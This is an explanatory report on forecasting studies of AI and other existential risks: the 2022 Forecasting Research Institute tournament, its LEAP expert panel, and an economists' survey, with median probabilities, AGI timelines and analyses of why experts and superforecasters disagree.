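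The logic is easiest to see with a squared penalty. Suppose a participant predicts $r$ for another group whose typical answer turns out to be $m$. The expected penalty is

$$E[(r-m)^2] = (r-E[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

which is smallest when $r$ equals the answer the participant expects from the group. The method therefore rewards a good guess about other people, and it rewards a good guess about the world only if those other people are themselves well informed. Karger's own example is a stranger on a New York street. Someone paid to predict what that stranger would say about a complicated topic might sensibly write 50%, whatever they thought of the topic.

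His team tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for being close to what superforecasters said. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-run questions, where superforecasters have a good record. It does little to justify the method for 2100, because critics dispute whether superforecasters are well informed about that far ahead.

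In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who did best on this measure and 0.38% among all superforecasters. This does not necessarily show that the sceptics are better judges of the risk, because predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting the future. Superforecasters did better than experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

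The medians that people usually quote from the tournament are the participants' own probabilities for 2100. Participants were paid for the accuracy of their short-run forecasts but not for the accuracy of these long-run ones, and the reciprocal scores came from a separate exercise.

### The forecasts for 2100

The tournament used the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The medians for 2100 were as follows.

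| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 4 | 2 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |
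| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |

The "domain experts" in each row are specialists in the danger that row names, so the nuclear rows cover about 12 experts and the AI rows about 30 different ones. Only the superforecasters are the same group in every row.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters and domain experts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, however, the ratios were similar. The nuclear specialists' probability was 7.4 times the superforecasters', and the AI specialists' was 7.9 times. For catastrophes, the groups differed by a factor of two on nuclear war and nearly six on AI. The only extinction risk on which they plainly agreed was from natural causes, where both could consult a long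 record of asteroids and eruptions.

The ratio matters in Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the dangers it brings. The annual extinction risk he derived from the experts' forecasts was 143 times the risk he derived from the superforecasters'. His two estimates of ordinary mortality risk differed 18-fold, but both were too low to change his conclusion. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' forecasts. Karger advises running the calculation with both sets and being uncertain about any conclusion that depends on which set is used.

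The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI rose with the date, from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey, by contrast, gave a median of 5% whether or not the question set a 100-year limit. The comparison somewhat favors the tournament, because its participants saw all the dates together and could make their answers consistent, while each AI Impacts respondent saw only one version of the question.

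Although their probabilities differed, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. A superforecaster can think AI has a 0.4% chance of ending humanity and still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

### Whether the disagreement is about timing

Superforecasters may have been less worried because they expected powerful AI later. The organisers asked participants when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length about machines smarter than humans, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Relying on one named person spares the organisers from writing a definition that everybody accepts, but it also means that participants are forecasting his standards as well as the technology. Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, gives these medians.

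| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A second question used a more technical definition, a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a classic Atari game from about 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what either group would say now.

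The samples are also very small. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that economic growth was among the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%, but only five AI experts had answered. In a survey just after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered, and their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters. Most of the original disagreement may therefore have been due to which five experts happened to reply.

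Wording also affected forecasts in the same survey, as it did when AI Impacts asked about tasks and occupations. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, but their median probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists was about 20%. If the two questions described the same thing, the 2070 probability would have to be at least as high as the 2050 one.

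The survey also allows a rough split of the gap in extinction forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 20% and 6%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.13% and 1.2%, a ratio of about nine, which matches the ratio between the unconditional forecasts of the people who took this survey (0.225% and 2%). The experts' higher chance of AGI accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and their higher chance of extinction if AGI came accounts for a factor of six.

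This is an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, and the survey used the word "extinction" without the threshold of 5,000 survivors. If the condition is instead a year of 15% growth, the gap shrinks to 1% against 3%. Even so, the groups seem to have disagreed much more about whether advanced AI would kill nearly everyone than about whether it would exist. Scott Alexander drew the same conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

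In their written arguments, worried participants expected progress to continue, doubted that developers could make AI systems share human values, and thought that people would hand over control because the systems were useful. Less worried participants expected regulation or technical limits to intervene. They also argued that extinction would be hard to carry out, because reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people would mean finding isolated tribes and island populations that pose no threat to AI. Someone persuaded by that point could still expect AI to take over the world, but their answer to a question about extinction would not show this.

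### What identical wording rules out

Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions, some of them three pages long, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Superforecasters and experts therefore forecast the same event, with the same threshold and deadline. An extra word in the question or a different list of answers cannot explain the result, though either could explain the difference between AI Impacts' researchers and the Harvard audience.

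Participants could still have read the same definitions differently. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people. One forecaster might count that as a catastrophe caused by AI, while another might count it as a biological catastrophe, regardless of the written definition. Experts who study such scenarios are more likely to have them in mind.

The two groups may also have differed in how they use very small numbers. Karger accepts that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of rare events from people. In a separate experiment, members of the public gave vastly lower answers when his team asked for odds and showed them examples of rare events. Nobody ran that experiment on the tournament's participants. In the comments below the institute's announcement, an employee guessed that the format would affect them less, since most experts had considered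 views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the public's answers had moved about a millionfold, so even a far weaker effect could change experts' figures enormously. If the effect were stronger for experts than for superforecasters, it would explain part of the gap between them.

Superforecasters and domain experts gave nearly identical answers on asteroids and other natural dangers, which is evidence against the idea that experts simply write larger numbers for everything unlikely. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may override such a habit only when they have a historical record to consult.

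The organisers had also given participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Both groups read the list, so it cannot by itself explain why their forecasts differed, but one group may have trusted it more than the other. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all.

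### Four months of argument

In the first, private stage, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. Nearly all the movement came from the experts, and the superforecasters' median fell slightly instead of rising toward theirs. Karger says the change is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but he puts little weight on it. Independence is doubtful because the forecasters had been arguing in teams.

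Attrition makes the change harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A median can halve because people change their minds or because those with high forecasts leave. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway, and that the final medians are therefore still representative. He concedes that attrition is a serious problem for measuring persuasion. For the next project, his team planned to send experts a survey instead of asking for four months of their time.

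Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, offer an explanation for the stalemate. Ideal reasoners should have changed their forecasts when they met good new arguments, but people may not if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think and know that nobody will check their answers for decades. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and overestimated how much risk other participants would see.

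The second finding counts against the believers because it means they misjudged the opinions around them. The first is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who expects danger only after AI passes a threshold in the 2040s, for example, would have ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Confirmation bias would also affect both sides, and the superforecasters changed their forecasts even less.

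The debate may not have been very good. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly and that the time would have been better spent on a few central disagreements. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. Other participants remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. One spent 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, says that some were excellent and some were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

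He would now ask fewer questions and structure the arguments more. The institute tried that in 2023 with a smaller debate about AI alone, and the two sides stayed far apart there too.

### Differences inside each group

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first stage, superforecasters' probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2030 ranged from 0% to 21.9%, while their final median was one in a million. Probably only a handful gave answers near the top of that range, but they show that people with good forecasting records can still give high estimates. Famous AI researchers differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero. The tournament included only 32 AI experts, so the choice of whom to invite could easily have moved their median.

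Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Rodriguez asked whether this just meant that some participants were pessimists. Karger thinks it may reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient civilisation is, which he cannot distinguish from temperament. He also suggests that participants may expect AI to make the other dangers worse, so that one belief about AI raises all their figures. A habit of writing 5% for anything alarming would produce the same pattern. The correlation suggests that arguments about AI alone could explain only part of a participant's forecast, which may be why hearing more of them changed forecasts so little.

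### Who the participants were

The gap between the two groups' medians on total extinction is unlikely to be due to chance. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the median was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for domain experts. The superforecasters' median was about 1%, so their interval cannot extend above about 2%, and the experts' was about 6%, so theirs cannot extend below about 2%. The intervals measure how much the medians would vary if the organisers drew more people of the same kind. They don't show whether the organisers invited the right kind of people.

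Reviewers have asked for more statistical work. The Unjournal, which publishes open assessments of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) the year before the journal version. It later used the AI model Claude to compare the versions. According to this comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the researchers had not adopted several larger suggestions, including further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the comparison could be wrong and invited the researchers to respond.

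The most common criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and many of whose members are concerned about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk. The tournament therefore partly compared people inside and outside a community with strong views on the question.

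The experts did not simply repeat that community's figures, however. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%, while the experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Their estimate for nuclear war was higher than his. They gave extinction a 0.55% chance, while he gave existential catastrophe, a broader category, 0.1%. The institute has released the raw data, so a critic could compare experts who had been to a meetup with those who had not. A large difference would support the criticism, although it could also mean that people join the movement because they already think the risk is high.

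Selection could have biased the samples in either direction. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. A commenter suggested that experts who volunteer to debate the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a control. That would be a good test, but the tournament had no such group.

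McCluskey objected that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and the organisers say that the sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. But the 32 AI experts also included people from think tanks and advocacy, so probably few were working machine learning researchers. Having so few is unlikely to have inflated the 3%. The best available evidence is from AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, in which researchers chosen purely for their publications gave medians of at least 5%, though for a broader event that included severe disempowerment.

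The remaining explanation is that the two groups used different methods. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened, and adjust it. Experts did much the same where a record existed. Alexander notes that the groups gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened. Many superforecasters pointed to 75 years of overexcited predictions about AI and to the internet's modest effect on economic growth. McCluskey thought that someone who relied on news headlines would reasonably have seen hype in 2022, and that it was hard to put into words the evidence that this time was different.

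A base rate depends on which events one counts as similar. If AI is another consumer technology, past cases suggest a low risk. If it is the arrival of something more capable than humans, the closest precedent might be what happened to other species when humans spread, and the starting figure is much higher. Forecasting elections and commodity prices gives superforecasters little practice at choosing between these comparisons, and knowing how neural networks work does not settle the choice for experts.

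The short-run questions have not identified the better judges either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Karger had expected muddled results because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given much the same short-run forecasts.

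## A monthly panel that asks several professions the same questions

The 2022 tournament compared superforecasters with specialists in each danger, so it could not show whether professions differ in what they expect from AI. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks several professions the same questions about AI every month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as in many ways a follow-up to the tournament. Panellists must answer all or nearly all of the questions, and they answer once and alone. The institute dropped the tournament's teams because arguing in them had settled little.

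### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. For computer scientists, it listed the most-cited authors, balanced by age, and people who wrote top-rated papers at leading conferences. It drew economists from the most-cited authors on AI and technology, a US panel of prominent economists, and conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, it listed contributors to frontier models and staff of heavily funded AI companies, and for policy, researchers at think tanks such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others.

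| Profession | People on the lists | Of those, completed a survey | Share | Panel members by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |

The last column adds up to 339 experts. This is more than the third column's total, probably because it includes people who joined by recommendation. Some people also changed category, such as a much-cited academic who now works at an AI company. Besides the experts, the panel includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had been keen participants in earlier studies by the institute.

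So few people took part that respondents may differ from those who did not reply, and on two measures they do. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, against 18%. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a standard polling method that gives more weight to under-represented kinds of respondent until the sample matches the target on age, region, employer and so on. The typical forecast did not change, and none moved by as much as 0.4 of a standard deviation. This suggests that the excess of respondents with ties to effective altruism, a common complaint about the 2022 sample, had little effect on the forecasts. The result is less reassuring about the shortage of laboratory staff, because raking assumes that the few who replied think like the many who did not.

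The lists also narrow who counts as an economist or policy analyst here. Most of the economists study AI or new technology, and the policy researchers work at think tanks, many of them on AI full time. Economists who never think about AI might differ from computer scientists much more than the panel's economists do.

### Questions, pay and written reasons

Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event. Others ask about a quantity, such as the share of US electricity that AI will use, and panellists usually give three figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. A few ask what the panel will think at a later date. Every question comes with a resolution criterion and, where possible, past data.

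Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. The institute adds prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. In the first three waves, the three groups wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts.

These reasons can reveal misreadings that are not visible in the probabilities alone. One question asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000 for their importance and difficulty. People who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help from AI. People who gave low ones tended to count only a contribution that humans could not have made without it, which is closer to the written criterion. Part of the gap therefore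 came from different readings of "assist", even though everyone had the same definition. The institute dropped another question, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many respondents had misunderstood it.

### Four professions, similar forecasts

The first three waves, in 2025, covered AI progress, science and adoption. Murphy and colleagues took the 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. On each one, they compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, making 408 comparisons in total. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. The four groups gave much the same forecasts, contrary to the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and AI companies' employees are enthusiastic.

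If the professions were identical, about 20 results would be significant at the 5% threshold, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But the same people answered every question, so the comparisons overlap, and one or two unusual groups of respondents could easily account for the extra 12. With about 70 people in each group, a test will reliably detect a difference of around half a standard deviation but will often miss a smaller one. The result rules out a large divide between professions on these questions, but not a modest one.

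Individual experts disagreed a great deal. On the share of sales of newly approved US drugs that would come from AI-discovered ones in 2040, a quarter of experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. To compare this disagreement with each person's own uncertainty, the institute split the total variance of the forecasts in two:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each expert's forecast} + \text{variance between experts' central forecasts}$$

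Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100. The central forecasts are each 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement between the experts accounts for half of the total variance. The panel's actual split is similar, with 51% of the variance between experts and 49% within their forecasts. This split is an estimate, because the institute had to fit a probability distribution to each person's three figures.

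Since professions hardly differed, most of that 51% must come from differences between colleagues in the same field. Some of the disagreement is clearly real. One expert wrote that the years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years, while another called progress over the same period immense and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

Superforecasters' forecasts were also close to the experts', and the two were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% of cases and more in 4%. A few gaps were large. The median expert thought self-driving vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales in 2040, and experts expected 25%.

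Forecasters can give similar numbers for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave, the two groups again gave close forecasts on most questions, including the growth of data centres. Some panellists attributed the building boom and high company valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would earn companies far more money without extra staff. Panellists with these opposing views would react very differently to a stock market crash. Forecasters can also agree and be wrong. The median expert expected AI to reach a certain score on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but it did so soon after the survey closed.

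### Why the tournament found a bigger gap

The panel's early waves do not contradict the tournament's eightfold gap on extinction, because they covered other events. Forecasters can start from past data when they estimate electricity use, drug sales and working hours in 2030 or 2040, and the tournament's participants also tended to agree where such data existed.

The panel also has ten times as many AI experts as the tournament had, and a smaller share of them have ties to effective altruism. The four professions agreed on questions about progress and adoption. The institute's published summary of its later questions about mass deaths does not divide the experts by profession, so economists and computer scientists may still differ on the risk of catastrophe.

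The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI was mostly hype has since seen a good deal of evidence against that view. Superforecasters changed their forecasts in response to it in the panel's later waves.

### When general AI might arrive

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when artificial general intelligence would exist. It defined this as a system on sale that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute asked respondents to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

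The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional, someone with the experts' median answers thinks there is a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), not 50%. The experts also gave 2065 as the year by which there was a 75% chance, if the event happens. Interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2065 gives an overall 50% chance by about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but the unconditional date must be later than 2050.

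Both groups and members of the public also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters therefore now expected faster progress than experts on both questions. In 2022 their median date for general AI had been 14 years later than the AI experts'. The definitions and the experts have changed since, so the sizes of the two gaps are hard to compare, but the order of the groups has reversed.

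A panel can show whether this comes from people changing their minds, because it has earlier answers from the same individuals. The eighth wave repeated a question from the first, about nine months earlier, on how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of news moved the superforecasters this much on impact, although four months of argument in 2022 had barely moved them on extinction. They also had more to correct, since Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had.

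*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel's forecasts contained a lot of noise. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so the overall rise is a small difference between large movements in both directions.

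### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered severe harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, with the usual 10% threshold. Panellists answered once assuming slow AI progress by 2030, with AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work. The unconditional figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

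| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No condition | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The panel's unconditional 5% for 2100 lies between the tournament's 12% for AI specialists and 2.13% for superforecasters. The fall from 12% to 5% is probably due more to who took part than to changes of mind, because the panel's experts are a broader group. AI has also advanced faster since 2022 than most experts expected, which would normally raise their estimates.

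In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. They also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. People who attributed a large share to AI thought it would be involved in almost any catastrophe, while those who attributed a small share treated the other dangers as separate.

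The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. The experts' 62% is about 30 times the 2% they gave for a catastrophe by the same date, and either figure could be reported as their probability of an "AI disaster".

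The superforecasters' higher figure is also a reason not to assume that they always see less danger than other groups. Yet they had been the most optimistic group in the eighth wave, when 70% expected AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology that people expect to run power grids and vehicles, so someone can expect AI to reach it and still think AI will be good overall.

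### Agreeing on both scenarios and still disagreeing

Conditional forecasts help locate a disagreement. As a simplification, suppose that AI progress by 2030 can only be slow or rapid, and that two people both accept the panel's medians for 2100, 2% if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 50% chance. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are

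$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 2.8\%$$

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 6\%$$

The two people agree completely about how dangerous each kind of progress would be, although the second person's figure is more than twice the first's and in a debate they would sound like a sceptic and a worrier. They disagree about the speed of progress, so arguments about whether AI systems can share human values would not settle their dispute. By 2031 they would know which scenario had happened, and both would then give the same probability, either 2% or 10%.

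People can also reach the same total from different estimates. A third person might give rapid progress a 10% chance but put the risk at 24% if it happens and 4% if it does not. Their overall figure is 6%, the same as the second person's, although the two disagree on every estimate behind it.

The panel's figures allow a similar calculation in reverse. If only the two scenarios existed, an unconditional 5% for 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, because 5% is three-eighths of the way from 2% to 10%. The figures for 2030 and 2050 imply about 24% and 25%. One person's chance of rapid progress by 2030 should not depend on which deadline a later question mentions. The mismatch may come from the simplification, since the panel's scenarios also include moderate progress, whose risk lies in between. Rounding and the use of medians from different people could also contribute. None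 of these percentages is the panel's forecast of rapid progress. Nor is the 23% from the first wave, which was the average forecast of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its launch materials on this point, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Conditional forecasts can't be used to predict what would happen if a government deliberately slowed AI down, because a future with slow progress might also differ in other ways, such as having a weaker economy or stricter laws. It is also possible to score only the forecast whose condition comes true. For example, the median expert expects the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and the actual figure, available by 2032, can be compared with only one of those forecasts.

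### What the same question settles

As in the tournament, the groups on the panel answer the same questions, so differences in wording cannot explain a gap between two of them. The exact criteria also determine which events count, sometimes in ways that would surprise newspaper readers. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

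Asking every group the same question is less helpful when the groups agree, because the question itself may have produced the agreement. When panellists forecast the share of work hours assisted by generative AI, they saw a past figure of 2%. It came from an early draft of a study and was later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%. Anyone who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would have said about 37% if the question had shown the later figure, while anyone who imagined the workplace of 2030 directly would still have said 18%. The survey doesn't show which method panellists used. If economists and computer scientists both started from 2%, that shared starting point may explain part of their agreement.

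Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving panellists the same background data makes their forecasts less independent. They have tested different default settings in the answer boxes and different orders of options. Splitting each profession at random and giving each half different past figures would show how much of the agreement comes from seeing the same figures. Publishing the results of each wave could also make forecasts less independent, since panellists can compare their answers with everyone else's and may drift towards the middle over three years.

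Some participants also drop out. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. At least a third of the original experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison of the first and eighth waves. Those who stayed did change their answers, but the views of those who stopped replying may have changed differently.

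Giving every panellist the same question does not ensure that others will agree on how to describe the answers. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, disputes the institute's summary of the fifth wave.

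## Economists' forecasts and what they disagree about

On the monthly panel, economists and computer scientists made similar forecasts of AI progress and adoption, but they could still expect different consequences from the same progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists how AI would affect US growth, employment and wealth by 2030 and 2050. It asked the same questions of 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies, 25 from think tanks and similar bodies), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public.

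Forecasting AI's effect on growth requires forecasting both how capable AI will become and what AI that capable would do to the economy. The institute asked about the two separately to find out which of them people disagree about.

### Who answered, and what they answered

The institute contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished the survey. Respondents spent eight hours on it on average and were paid $100 an hour. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 43 work on growth and technological change, 24 work on the economics of AI, and only two come from the group of famous economists. Respondents were younger, less cited and more often European than the invitees. When the panel's researchers reweighted the answers, some long-range employment forecasts shifted noticeably, but most other results changed little.

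Respondents read descriptions of three scenarios for AI in 2030 and divided 100% probability among them. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. Under rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a human, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Respondents then forecast each economic measure once with no condition and once under each scenario.

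The table gives the average probability that each group put on moderate or rapid progress, and its median forecasts of annual US growth.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | If progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49 | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
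| US public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups give almost the same forecasts for AI progress and for economic growth to 2030. Their forecasts diverge only when they are asked to assume rapid AI progress and look ahead to 2050. In that case, AI experts expect annual growth to be nearly two percentage points higher than economists do.

The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth is only slightly above the 2.4% of the previous five years, but it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the institute collected for the same period, most of which are close to 2%. In their written reasons, economists noted that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power to offset some of the gains. If AI progresses rapidly, they forecast 3.5% growth, which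 would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than their unconditional forecast implies. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

The study's most quotable number, 10 million lost jobs, comes from its employment forecasts. The economists' median forecast for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 55.0% in 2050 if progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. The institute multiplied the difference by the 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, got about 11 million and rounded down. It therefore counted people who had left the labour force, not lost jobs, and attributed the whole difference between the two scenarios to AI.

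The public's and the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 differed by a tenth of a percentage point, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists.

### Ranges and single figures

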